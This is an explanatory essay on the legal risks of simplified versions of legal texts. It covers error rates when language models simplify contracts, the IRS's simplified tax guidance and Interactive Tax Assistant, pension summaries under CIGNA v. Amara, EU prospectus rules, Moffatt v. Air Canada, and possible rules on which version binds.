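A low error rate per sentence can still mean that most simplified documents contain a mistake. If each sentence has the same chance p of being wrong, and mistakes occur independently, then for a document of n sentences:

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a document of 100 sentences, about the length of a modest tenancy agreement.

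| Error rate per sentence | Average number of wrong sentences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 99% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 5% |

To produce a document with no mistakes 95 percent of the time, a model would have to misstate only about one sentence in 2,000.

The Quebec scores suggest that GPT-4 Turbo fell far short of this. Even student C, the most lenient, must have scored at least 13 percent of the passages below 7. If a policy contained 20 passages as hard as these, the chance of at least one scoring below 7 would be more than 90 percent. Some low scores may reflect small faults that would never affect a claim, so this is not the chance that a customer would lose money.

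Mistakes are probably not independent. A model that misreads "Unoccupied" in one clause of a home insurance policy is likely to misread it in the others. Suppose the 100 sentences fall into ten groups of ten, each group depends on one defined term, and the model has a 1 percent chance of misreading each term. If misreading a term makes all ten sentences wrong, the error rate per sentence is still 1 percent, but the chance that the document contains a mistake is about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent if mistakes were independent. Documents with mistakes have at least ten wrong sentences each, so checking a few random sentences is more likely to reveal a mistake in them than in a document with only one wrong sentence. Most documents would still pass the check because they contain no mistakes.

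The error rate for the whole document is most useful to issuers. An insurer that publishes one simplified policy for 50,000 customers can expect almost every clause to matter to someone. A tenant who pastes a lease into a chatbot to ask about the deposit relies on only a few sentences, so their risk is much closer to the rate for a single sentence. But that rate is an average, and people in a dispute tend to consult clauses with conditions and exceptions, where models do worst.

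### Current models

None of these studies measures how often the strongest models of late 2026 misstate a legal text. The Quebec study tested GPT-4 Turbo under poor conditions, with isolated passages, a one-line instruction and a length limit. A current model given the whole policy and clear instructions to keep every condition would very probably make fewer mistakes, but the older results are too inconsistent to predict how many fewer.

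Newer models do not always make fewer mistakes on legal tasks. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and counted the citations they invented. GPT-5.1 invented citations at a significantly higher rate than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. This is weak evidence about simplification, because a model that simplifies a lease is given the text, while one that drafts a legal argument from memory must recall real cases. GPT-5.1 is also no longer among the strongest models. But the result is a good reason to measure a new model's error rate before assuming it is lower.

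A useful measurement would need at least two lawyers to review each clause, with the whole contract in front of them, and versions by human writers for comparison. The lawyers could record whether each change would alter the outcome of a plausible claim, rather than give an overall score. This would be expensive. Beauchemin and colleagues spent less than $5 generating their simplified passages but budgeted $5,000 for judging them. They did not attempt whole contracts, and note that an existing collection of contracts annotated by experts is estimated to have cost millions of dollars. Much of the expense would recur with each new model, because lawyers would have to read all of its versions.

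## What happens when an authority explains complex law in simple words?

Better language models will probably drop fewer exceptions by accident, but officials also drop some on purpose. People who know a rule well may explain only the part that most readers need, because the full rule would fill a page and discourage many of them from reading it. Tax is a good place to study this, since almost everyone in the United States is subject to income tax law and few could work out from the statute how it applies to them.

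In *Simplexity* (2017), the law professors Blank and Osofsky gave that name to government explanations that present complex law clearly and simply without pointing out its complexity. The law itself remains complex, because simplifying it would mean changing the statute or regulations so that there is less to explain. Blank and Osofsky studied the publications in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, explains the rules to taxpayers. They found that the IRS often presents contested law as clear, adds its own interpretation, or leaves out details such as exceptions.

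### Smoke, plumbing and teeth

*Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) gives an example of contested law. A stroke patient with breathing difficulties lives in a city that fills with wildfire smoke. On a doctor's strong advice, the patient leaves until the air clears, but sees no doctor while away. If the travel counts as a medical expense, the patient may be able to deduct it from taxable income.

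Courts have decided similar cases both ways. In 1949, the US Tax Court rejected a claim for trips that a cardiologist had recommended for the taxpayer's wife, partly because the couple had taken similar trips as holidays. In 1954, it let another couple deduct trips to Florida, where their doctors had sent them for the sunlight, although one of them saw no doctor there. The IRS publication on medical expenses does not mention this disagreement. It allows travel costs when the journey is mainly for medical services and is essential to receiving them. The smoke patient received no such services and will probably conclude that there is nothing to claim.

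The IRS adds a gloss when it explains a rule using a test that the rule doesn't contain. In *Smart Takes*, Osofsky imagines a pizza shop owner who pays $6,000 to fix the plumbing after a flood, twice the usual annual bill. The owner has heard that "improvements" are not deductible. An IRS publication describes improvements as "generally major expenditures", and $6,000 seems major. But the regulations contain no such test, and some of their examples suggest that the owner may be able to deduct the cost.

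When the IRS explains tax law in simple words, it sometimes leaves out exceptions. Its publication lists artificial teeth as a medical expense, but the statute generally excludes cosmetic procedures, so an aspiring model who replaces their teeth to look better cannot deduct the cost. The publication also says that teeth whitening is not deductible, but the statute allows some cosmetic treatment for disfigurement from disease or injury, which might cover a cancer patient whose teeth were discoloured by chemotherapy. Even experts cannot be sure, because an IRS ruling on discoloration from age left that question open.

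The entry on artificial teeth favours the taxpayer, while the entries on whitening, travel and improvements favour the government. But following a favourable entry is not necessarily good for the taxpayer, because the IRS may later demand the tax.

### Prepared answers

From 2019 to 2023, Blank and Osofsky looked for the same habits in the automated guidance tools of every US federal agency, as they describe in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025). They did part of the work for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work. They concentrated on two tools, the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA) and Emma, the immigration service's chatbot.

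The ITA asks a series of questions with fixed choices. For the smoke patient, it would work roughly like this:

1. The user chooses medical expenses as the topic, then "Trip Expenses" from a long list.
2. The tool asks whether the trip was primarily for, and essential to, receiving qualified medical care.
3. If the user answers no, the tool displays a statement that the expenses are not deductible.
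4. If the user answers yes, it asks whether the trip was merely for a change of environment or a general improvement in health.

The ITA is a decision tree, and the IRS wrote every possible answer in advance. Zelenak notes in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance* that such trees have existed on paper since 1963 and the ITA only makes them easier to use. Emma lets people ask questions in their own words. Its software interprets the question and then, as Lawsky explains of such programs, selects prewritten text. Zelenak compares the result to a specialised web search, which offers possibly relevant material without deciding the user's case.

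Neither tool composes text, so neither can garble an exception the way a language model can. But the ITA cannot account for a fact it never asks about. In one of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a chronically ill taxpayer pays for an aide at home, and the tool answers that household help is not a deductible medical expense. Wallace writes in *Democratizing to Protect Against Government "Slop"* that an experienced tax professional could establish from the statute and its legislative history that such care can be deductible.

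*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) reports that Blank and Osofsky suspect the IRS chose answers that are right for most taxpayers, accepting that they would be wrong for some. If so, testing whether the ITA works as intended would not reveal a problem with its answer about home care.

Some of the questions also require legal knowledge. In another example, a student with a swimming scholarship has to tell the ITA how much of it was payment for services she had to perform. Her award letter requires her to stay fit enough to compete and perhaps to help with fundraising, so she answers "All", and the tool replies that the scholarship is taxable. That may be wrong, but she would have to know the law on scholarships to see that the question was misleading.

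*Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2020) argues that simplexity is more powerful in an automated tool than in a leaflet because the tool's answers are personalised, unqualified and instant. Emma is more cautious about individual cases, but Blank and Osofsky (2023) criticise it for simplifying technical information, answering questions too narrowly and leaving out discretionary guidance.

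### What taxpayers conclude

In October 2023, Cauble tested how non-experts interpret this guidance. Each of 2,191 US adults read about one of four situations facing a taxpayer called Alice. Some saw extracts from an IRS publication, others saw the ITA's questions and answer, and a third group read an invented telephone call based on the ITA. The table shows how many people in the first two groups reached a wrong conclusion or, in the last two situations, a possibly wrong one.

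| Alice's situation | Wrong or possibly wrong conclusion | IRS publication | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wins a fridge in a raffle and directs the organisers to send it to a friend | She can leave it out of her income | 43% | 29% |
| She replaces her teeth to look better | She can deduct the cost | 47% | 91% |
| She whitens her teeth after chemotherapy | She cannot deduct the cost | 78% | 95% |
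| She leaves a smoky city on a doctor's advice | She cannot deduct the cost | 77% | 53% |

The ITA did worst when it left out an exception that mattered. Its answers about teeth do not mention the rules on cosmetic procedures, and nearly everyone believed them. Even among people who had read the entries on both artificial teeth and cosmetic procedures, 47 percent still thought that the model could claim for whitening. Many reasoned that a specific entry must override a general one. Others inferred that whitening had no exceptions because the IRS had mentioned some for cosmetic surgery. Lawyers often read statutes this way, and the UK Supreme Court drew a similar inference from the missing sentence in the rewritten tax Act, but this is a poor way to read a leaflet that leaves things out to stay short.

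The ITA seems to have done better on the smoky city case partly by accident. Its follow-up question is whether a trip was merely for general health "even if the trip is made on the advice of a doctor". The IRS meant that a doctor's advice is not enough, but some participants seem to have thought it was a requirement, which Alice met. Fourteen people answered yes to this question, saw the tool's reply that the trip was not deductible, and still concluded that Alice could claim it.

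People's confidence did not indicate whether their answers were right. Depending on the group, 53 to 75 percent of those with a wrong or possibly wrong answer were very or extremely confident, compared with 53 to 76 percent of those who were probably right. A readability formula put the extracts at US grade levels between 6.9 and 12.6, but it would not have revealed the problem because such formulas cannot detect a missing exception.

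The publication probably works less well in practice than the survey suggests. Cauble picked out the relevant extracts, while a real taxpayer would have to find them in a 27-page document and might never see the entry on cosmetic procedures. Also, 54 percent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35 percent of US adults. All participants received some guidance, so it is unclear how many would have made the same mistakes without any.

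### Relying on the answer

An insurer that misdescribes its own policy may have to honour the description, but the IRS generally isn't bound by its publications, helpline or online tools, because they explain law that only Congress can change. Suppose a graduate who has just started a job uses the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA) to check whether the cost of a business degree is deductible. In an example from Blank and Osofsky's book, the reply appears favourable at first and mentions only at the end that employees can no longer deduct such costs. A graduate who misses the ending, enrols and claims the deduction will owe the tax, interest and possibly a penalty if the IRS audits them.

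Taxpayers can avoid the penalty in a few ways. The law cancels it automatically if they supplied accurate information and relied on wrong written advice that an IRS official gave in reply to a specific written request. The ITA's answers do not qualify because, according to its disclaimer, an answer "does not constitute written advice in response to a specific written request" under section 6404(f) of the tax code. Few lay readers will understand this wording. The two publications in Cauble's survey had no disclaimer.

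Taxpayers can also avoid some penalties by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Relying on informal guidance may help, but it is only one factor. In 2004, the Tax Court rejected this defence from a lawyer who claimed to have relied on the instructions for a tax form, holding that someone with legal training should have sought professional advice. In 2021, the IRS announced that relying on its published FAQs could count as reasonable cause. Its staff manual also allows relief for wrong advice given by telephone, depending partly on whether the IRS had provided the correct information elsewhere. Cauble warns that if "elsewhere" includes the formal sources of tax law, the rule will disadvantage people without advisers.

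None of this helps someone whose guidance was too strict. A chronically ill taxpayer who learns about the deduction for home care after the deadline for amending a tax return probably can't get the money back. In 1984, a federal court refused to extend the deadline for a taxpayer who had relied on an incorrect statement by an IRS agent.

Many people expect the law to be more lenient than it is. In Cauble's survey, 41 percent of participants thought Alice would escape a penalty over the raffle prize, and 48 percent thought so for the artificial teeth. In the other two situations, more participants (56 and 52 percent) thought she would get extra time to amend her return, which is the kind of relief the law is least likely to grant.

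### The two-tier objection

In *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky argue that the United States has two tiers of tax law. Statutes, regulations and court decisions bind the government, but few people can understand them, so the public gets explanations that are easier to read but not binding. The IRS can ignore an explanation in an audit if it is too generous, while people who follow one that is too strict are stuck with it in practice. In their view, the Plain Writing Act makes this worse by giving the ordinary readers it was meant to help a weaker substitute for the law.

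People with good advisers avoid both problems. A lawyer for the smoke patient could find the 1954 decision and claim the cost of the trip. Even if the claim failed, the patient would probably owe no penalty, because the law protects taxpayers who take a reasonable position. Without a lawyer, the same patient would read the publication and claim nothing.

An adviser can also request a letter ruling, in which the IRS states how it will treat a particular transaction. The taxpayer pays a fee, sets out all the relevant facts and law, and can generally rely on the reply. Cauble (2025) contrasts this with the ITA, whose users cannot add facts that its menus leave out.

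People who pay for tax help may still get advice based on the IRS's simplified explanations of the law. Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers which sources they would consult for a client's question, and 59 percent mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website. Most said they also look elsewhere, but 4 percent typically use IRS publications alone. Tax software and volunteer tax clinics also draw on the publications. The main divide is therefore between people who can afford a specialist and everyone else, including many who pay someone to complete a return.

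The harm from generous guidance is also uneven, because the IRS does not audit everyone equally. Cauble cites an estimate that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. One taxpayer may be billed with interest for a mistake that goes unnoticed on another's return.

### In defence of simple answers

In *The Uses and Abuses of Simplexity*, a published response to Blank and Osofsky, Zelenak (2017) agrees with their main conclusions and stresses that some simplexity is inevitable when the IRS explains immensely complex law to the public. Blank and Osofsky accept that simplexity has benefits, and they write in *Automated Agencies* that automated guidance is not uniquely problematic compared with the alternatives.

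Calling the IRS helpline or reading the statute also has drawbacks. In official tests between 2008 and 2019, the helpline answered between 90 and 96 percent of tax law questions correctly, so some callers got wrong answers. Reading the statute would be worse for most people. Cauble describes a 1980s experiment in which even accounting students answered more questions correctly, and faster, from a commercial explanation of a tax provision than from the provision itself.

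The raffle prize example shows that emphasising every exception can mislead readers. The publication tells winners to include prizes in their income and, close by, to leave out a prize they refuse to accept. Many participants decided that Alice had refused the fridge by giving it to a friend, although legally she had accepted it and then given it away. Fewer people made this mistake with the ITA's reply, which begins by stating that the prize is taxable and mentions refusal later.

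However, the ITA kept the exception and only made it less prominent, so this result does not show that leaving exceptions out is safe. In the two examples about teeth, where the tool did leave them out, more people reached a wrong or doubtful conclusion. A better approach is to give the usual answer first and then the exception, with a clear description of who should read on. That would have helped the model, the cancer patient and the taxpayer with an aide at home.

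### Proposed remedies

ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) recommends that agencies warn users of automated guidance tools where the law is unclear, publish the questions and prepared answers, let people keep a record, and connect them to a person when the tool fails. It also asks agencies to consider whether people who rely on a tool in good faith should be protected from penalties. Agencies are not required to follow these recommendations.

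Warnings take little effort to add but are easy to do badly. A general disclaimer on every answer casts as much doubt on simple questions as on hard ones, and taxpayers will learn to skip it. A warning that appears only for unsettled questions would be far more useful. For the smoke patient, one sentence would be enough: "Courts have sometimes allowed these costs when a doctor prescribed the trip for a specific illness." The IRS may not want to publicize arguments against its own position, but people with lawyers already know them.

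Penalty protection would remove the most obvious unfairness, which is that the IRS can penalize people for believing what it told them. Blank and Osofsky would give more protection to people who rely on fixed text, such as a publication, than to those who rely on tailored answers, because a tailored answer depends on what the user enters. Cauble replies that the answers from the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA) are not really tailored, because its menus are fixed and the IRS can foresee every combination of choices and the reply to each. This argument is convincing for the ITA, particularly now that users can print their choices and the result, so the IRS can check what they entered.

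Protection from penalties would not give the graduate the deduction or help the taxpayer who never claimed home care expenses. Cauble therefore also supports giving taxpayers extra time to amend a return after misleading guidance. The government would lose some revenue, but only money it was never entitled to collect.

Few taxpayers would read a published decision tree, but tax lawyers and advice centres would, and they could point out that the branch on household help has no question about illness, so that the IRS could add one. Each extra question makes the tool slower, and the IRS already estimates that the questions on medical expenses take 15 minutes. Cauble suggests that many users would answer a longer series of simple factual questions to get a clearer answer. She also recommends testing guidance on ordinary readers, because experts might not predict that so many people would think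 the entry on artificial teeth overrides the rule on cosmetic surgery.

Access to staff would probably help people with unusual circumstances most, since they could describe facts that no menu includes. It is also the most expensive remedy. In 2025 the IRS instead planned to close more than 110 offices with taxpayer assistance centres and fired about 6,700 employees, some of whom it later reinstated, at least temporarily. These cuts are likely to affect poorer taxpayers most. In a 2017 survey, about half of respondents with incomes below $20,000 said they would be very likely to seek help at a local IRS office, compared with about 30 percent of those earning more than $50,000.

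### Generated answers

In 2025, Blank and Osofsky reported that no federal agency was using generative AI to write customised legal answers for the public, or had indicated that it was trying to. Agencies feared that the answers would depart from the law. Zelenak thinks they were mainly afraid of embarrassment, because people would forgive a general chatbot for an absurd tax answer but not the IRS. He expected agencies to stick to decision trees and searches for the near future. Wallace thought generated answers were "just around the corner", since the public would come to expect them.

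People can also put their tax questions to a commercial chatbot. In April 2025, Zelenak looked for the amount above which a payer had to report freelance income on a particular form. The ITA did not cover the question, but the free version of ChatGPT correctly gave $600. Congress has since raised the threshold to $2,000 for 2026, so that answer would now be out of date. Zelenak adds that nobody can use a chatbot's mistake as a defence against tax or penalties, but that this matters little if its answers are nearly always right. The lack of a defence would still matter to the taxpayer with an aide at home, for whom the usual answer is wrong.

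Wallace would rather give generative AI to IRS staff, who could use it to find the relevant rule faster while a caller explains the facts. The ITA began as an internal program that guided helpline employees to the right questions. An employee can notice when a caller mentions a chronic illness that the program's questions do not cover, but this requires enough staff to answer the phones.

Using a language model to answer the public's questions would also weaken Cauble's argument for protecting ITA users from penalties, because that argument depends on the IRS being able to foresee every answer. The agency would have to promise leniency to taxpayers who relied on answers that none of its staff had read. Without that promise, taxpayers would risk penalties for relying on a system that the government had chosen and encouraged them to use.

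## Which text counts when the simple version and the binding one differ?

Insurers, pension funds and airlines, unlike a tax agency, write both the binding text and the simple one, so a court could hold them to either. Courts and legislators have dealt with conflicts between such texts for decades, mostly over human-written summaries, and have reached quite different answers.

### Pension summaries

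US employers that offer a pension or health plan must give workers a summary of it. By law, the average participant must be able to understand the summary, and it must be accurate and comprehensive enough to inform people of their rights and obligations (Bloomberg Law, *When the SPD and the Plan Conflict*, 2010).

In 1998 the insurer CIGNA changed its staff pension. The old plan paid an annuity based on salary and length of service, and the new one paid a lump sum that grew with yearly contributions and interest, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*. CIGNA told employees that the change would improve their benefits. It made some employees' benefits worse, partly because their opening balance left out the value of an old right to retire early.

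In *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011), employees sought the benefits their company had led them to expect. The Justice Department supported them in a brief, arguing that workers who showed likely harm should receive the benefits described in the summary unless the employer could prove that the mismatch with the plan was harmless. The US Supreme Court rejected that approach. It held that a summary gives information about the plan but is not part of it, so workers cannot enforce its wording as plan terms.

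In a passage quoted in *Inconceivable?* (Wiedenbeck, 2025), the judges worried that binding summaries would push employers to describe plans "in the language of lawyers", with every qualification included, which would defeat the purpose of a summary. They asked readers to consider the difference between a will and the summary of a will.

The employees could still seek relief under another section of the same Act, which allows "appropriate equitable relief". The court discussed three forms of it. A judge can rewrite the plan to match what the employer told people (reformation), hold the employer to a statement that someone relied on (estoppel), or order a trustee to compensate for a loss caused by a breach of duty (surcharge). Employees must show actual harm, but they do not always have to show that they relied on the summary. In 2014 an appeals court held that CIGNA's fraudulent disclosures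 justified rewriting its plan. Wiedenbeck warns that the Supreme Court could still narrow these remedies, because it has not awarded money on this basis since.

SCOTUSblog gives two versions of the ruling in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara*. The formal version says that the trial court had no authority to change the pension plan under one section of ERISA but did have it under another. The "Plain English Holding" says that courts may order changes to a pension plan to remedy false disclosures. The plain version is correct, and most readers will find it more useful. But it doesn't mention that one of the sections gives courts no such authority, and an employee who sued under that section alone would lose.

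### What liability did to the summaries

The judges had good reason to worry. In the mid-1980s, lower courts began awarding money to workers whose summaries had promised too much or omitted an exclusion. Employers responded by having lawyers add every condition they could think of. A government advisory council concluded in 2005 that lawyers were writing the summaries for other lawyers, to protect employers from lawsuits. Washington University in St. Louis offers its staff five health plans, whose summaries run from 156 to 167 pages. In *Koehler v. Aetna* (2012), the summary was a word-for-word copy of the plan, which kept the two texts from conflicting but left workers without a summary.

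*Amara* did not reverse the trend. In 2015 the law firm Covington still saw courts pushing employers to include too much, and thought it entirely possible that summaries would become longer than the plans (Covington's *Reformation Claim May Proceed Despite Clear Plan Terms, Sixth Circuit Holds*). Employers can still have to pay for leaving a condition out of a summary, but rarely for writing an incomprehensible one. One exception is the Ninth Circuit's *King v. Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2017). UPS had given retired workers a 96-page summary and twelve later updates, each covering only the latest changes. According to Wiedenbeck, the court found that the notice of a lifetime limit on benefits was not reasonably understandable.

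Employers could also advertise their plans' benefits in brochures and informal messages with little risk, because courts usually treat the long official summary as fair warning that anything else may be unreliable. The simple explanations therefore moved into material that employers were seldom held responsible for. A new rule on simplified versions would have the same weakness if it covered an insurer's official leaflet but not the chatbot on its website.

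The law does reward employers for clarity in one way, since a clear summary can protect a benefit fund from liability when its staff give wrong information. Frank DeRogatis had lung cancer and was deciding when to retire. His wife Emily claimed that he delayed because benefit fund staff misinformed the couple. He died before retiring, and she received $787 a month, when the most generous option would have paid her about $1,080. In *In re DeRogatis* (2018), the Second Circuit held that wrong advice from staff could not change the terms of the pension plan. It also rejected her claim that the pension fund had breached its duty to inform, because the fund's written summary was clear. But it allowed a similar claim against the health fund to continue, because that fund's summary was not clear.

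### Texts that settle the question in advance

Some laws and licences state which text counts, so that courts do not have to work it out afterwards. A prospectus is the long document that a company usually has to publish before it offers shares or bonds to the public, and EU law generally requires a short summary at the front. Under the Prospectus Regulation, reproduced by Better Regulation (2019), nobody is liable "solely on the basis of the summary" unless, when read with the rest of the prospectus, it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent, or lacks key information that investors need. The main exception, for misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent summaries, also appeared in the directive that the regulation replaced (*Drawing up of the prospectus*, 2011).

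The words "read together" favour the company. Suppose a summary states that a bond pays 6 percent a year, while page 140 of the prospectus allows the company to skip payments in bad years. An investor who read only the summary has been misled. But to win, the investor would have to argue that the summary misleads even someone who has also read page 140, or that the right to skip payments was key information.

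Retail investors get a better rule for the key information document, a short leaflet that accompanies packaged investment products. Better Regulation's *Article 11* (2020) gives the UK version, under which the manufacturer can be liable if the leaflet is inconsistent with the relevant parts of the binding documents. Investors who show that they lost money by relying on the leaflet may claim damages, whether or not they could have found the inconsistency. Like the old prospectus directive, this rule covers translations of the short document. If a manufacturer is liable for its leaflet in another language, there seems little reason to exempt a version in simpler language.

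Much of the outcome for prospectuses still depends on national law. The investors' association BETTER FINANCE complains in its *Answer ESMA CfE Civil liability Prospectus* that the EU has no uniform rules on fault, causation or the amount of damages, which leads to inconsistent results.

EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1129 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) combines the Prospectus Regulation and its amendments up to June 2026 in one text, the version most people would want to read. According to its header, this text has no legal effect, the EU institutions accept no liability for it, and the authentic versions are in the Official Journal. So a reader who wanted certainty would have to apply each amendment by hand.

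Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, publishes standard licences that let authors share their work. Each has a short, readable "deed" and a "legal code", which is the actual licence. A notice on the deed states that the deed is not a licence and "has no legal value". The two differ slightly in emphasis. The main text of one deed forbids using the material "for commercial purposes", while the legal code forbids uses primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. Someone who charges a few coins to cover photocopying might conclude from the deed that this is forbidden, although the legal code probably allows it.

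This arrangement works well for Creative Commons because millions of people reuse a handful of licences, so one careful check of each deed benefits many of them. The organisation also has no stake in whether the deed favours the author or the user, whereas an insurer that simplifies its own policy does. A notice is also weaker protection than it looks. In a 1988 experiment that Wiedenbeck cites, 85 percent of people who read a benefit summary missed a disclaimer in small type near the end.

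### Doubt about the wording

If a contract can reasonably be read in two ways, courts in many countries prefer the reading that is worse for the drafter. This long-standing rule of contract law, known as *contra proferentem* ("against the drafter"), gives drafters a reason to be clear.

The EU turned this into a general rule for consumers in its 1993 directive on unfair contract terms. Written terms must be in plain, intelligible language, and in case of doubt the interpretation most favourable to the consumer prevails. In *Kásler* (2014), a case about a Hungarian mortgage in a foreign currency, the Court of Justice of the EU held that under the plain language duty a term must be grammatically clear and consumers must also be able to work out what it could cost them.

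Some US states go further for insurance. Under the doctrine of reasonable expectations, a court may honour what an ordinary customer would expect from a policy, even if a careful reading would have corrected the expectation. In *C & J Fertilizer v. Allied Mutual* (1975), burglars broke into an Iowa warehouse without leaving marks on the outside, but the policy defined burglary as a break-in that left such marks. The Iowa Supreme Court made the insurer pay because no ordinary customer would expect that definition. Other states reject the doctrine or apply it only to ambiguous wording.

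A simplified version can help a customer under either approach. If an insurer prints a plain explanation beside each clause and the two differ, the customer can fairly claim that the meaning is in doubt. Ken Adams warned drafters about this dispute over duplicate wording. A statement that the clause governs would weaken the customer's case. A separate leaflet is not part of the contract, so it creates no doubt about what the contract means, but it is good evidence of what customers expected, since the insurer created the expectation.

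### A chatbot's mistake

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the family. The website's chatbot told Moffatt that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. Its answer included a link to the actual policy, which ruled out requests after the trip. Moffatt booked at full price and applied for the reduced rate within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

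In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. The correct page was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. This is nearly the opposite of the DeRogatis case, where a clear official document outweighed the wrong advice. The difference is that US benefits law gives the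 summary a special status, while Moffatt had no indication of which part of the website to trust.

Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The decision contains two addition errors, each of ten dollars in the airline's favour, so by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.

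Beauchemin and colleagues cite the case as an example of the "legal gap" between a simplified text and what would hold in court, and call the chatbot's answer an AI hallucination. The decision does not establish that it was one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the answer may have been prewritten. This hardly matters for liability, since Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot.

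That reasoning would cover a simplified policy on an insurer's website, but the case is a weak precedent. In the e-mail discussion *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) among law academics, Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Another participant wondered whether a clause in the airline's conditions would have changed the result. Air Canada relied on such conditions but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide the point. An insurer that presents its simplified version under a prominent notice that only the policy counts would have a stronger defence than Air Canada had.

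A customer would also have to prove the loss. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, receipts, and a plausible claim that they would not have flown at full price. Someone who wrongly believes that a policy covers storm damage may have no screenshot, and may not be able to show that they would otherwise have bought different insurance. The family in the earlier example that turned off its water and paid for its own floor would find this even harder, because it would have to prove why it did not do something.

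### When the reader simplifies the text

A reader who has a chatbot simplify a contract can usually look only to the company behind the chatbot if the result is wrong.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six AI services, ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat, as of November 2025. None of the terms promised accuracy, and all made users responsible for the output. Paying customers had the same terms. Under DeepSeek's terms, only Chinese law applied, wherever the customer lived.

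Those terms may not all be enforceable. EU law treats a term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that several of the terms could be unfair because they make users responsible for output they cannot control. They call DeepSeek's clause on Chinese law unfair. Even if a disclaimer is struck out, the reader still has to prove that the provider owed them a duty and was careless, and that relying on the answer was reasonable.

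Warnings can make reasonable reliance hard to prove. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a link it could not open. The summary falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the accusation. Walters was the subject of the summary, not its reader, but a tenant who had seen the same warnings would still be asked why they trusted the answer.

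New EU legislation does little for such readers. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but under it people can claim compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed insurance payment. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

Another set of rules limits who may give legal advice. In the United States, anyone may publish general information about the law, but states usually allow only lawyers to advise people about their own case. "The lease requires 30 days' notice" is information, while "You can move out on 1 May" is advice because it applies the lease to one tenant's facts. A chatbot can go from one to the other in consecutive sentences. The limits can apply even to charities. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), a US appeals court overturned an order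 protecting a charity that wanted trained volunteers to help people complete a one-page form in debt cases, and sent the case back for reconsideration. In England, anyone may give legal advice, but only authorised people may do certain work, such as conducting a court case. In both countries, these rules mainly restrict who may advise and do little for a reader who loses money.

A chatbot's reading could still matter as evidence. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts weigh language models' predictions about a contract's missing terms like any other contestable evidence, and that the parties agree on a model in advance through a "Choice of Model" clause. Two companies with lawyers might negotiate such a clause fairly, but in a consumer contract the insurer or landlord would write it and could choose whichever model tended to favour its side.

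### Three possible rules

When an issuer provides a simplified version, a legislator or regulator could choose one of three rules: the original always governs, readers can recover what they lost by relying on the simple version, or the version more favourable to the reader governs.

Suppose a travel insurance policy covers skiing accidents on marked runs but not elsewhere, and a customer has an £8,000 hospital bill. The table shows what the insurer would owe.

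| Simple version and customer | Original governs | Reader may rely | More favourable version governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We cover skiing accidents." The customer believed it, left the marked runs and was hurt | Nothing | £8,000, with proof | £8,000 |
| The same version, but the customer never read it | Nothing | Nothing | £8,000 |
| "We do not cover skiing accidents." The customer was hurt on a marked run | £8,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |

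If the original always governs, insurers can publish simple versions cheaply and would publish many. But they would have little reason to check them, and a version that exaggerates the cover might help sales. The rule makes more sense where the issuer cannot change the binding text, as with a statute, or has no interest in the result, as with Creative Commons. Even then, the notice that the original governs has to be where people will see it.

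Protecting readers who rely on the simple version gives issuers a reason to check it and correct mistakes quickly. It also tempts issuers to add conditions until the simple version is as hard to read as a US benefit summary. Wiedenbeck proposes a "zone of security" for reasonable attempts to balance clarity and completeness. Employers would add a short overview to the long summary, with links to the main conditions, and courts would intervene only if employers abused their discretion in choosing what to leave out. This leniency needs limits, because leaving out exceptions is one of the most common mistakes that language models make. It seems reasonable to excuse an insurer for omitting a condition that affects one customer in ten thousand, but not one that affects every customer who skis.

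Readers would also need proof of what they saw, because a chatbot may write a different answer for every customer, while a leaflet is easy to find again. Wiedenbeck suggests that the US Labor Department might one day approve a chatbot in place of the written benefit summary, after testing it against summaries that people wrote. Wiedenbeck also suggests that each answer should quote or link to the plan. If the department approved a chatbot, it would also have to decide who pays for wrong answers and require employers to keep a copy of every answer.

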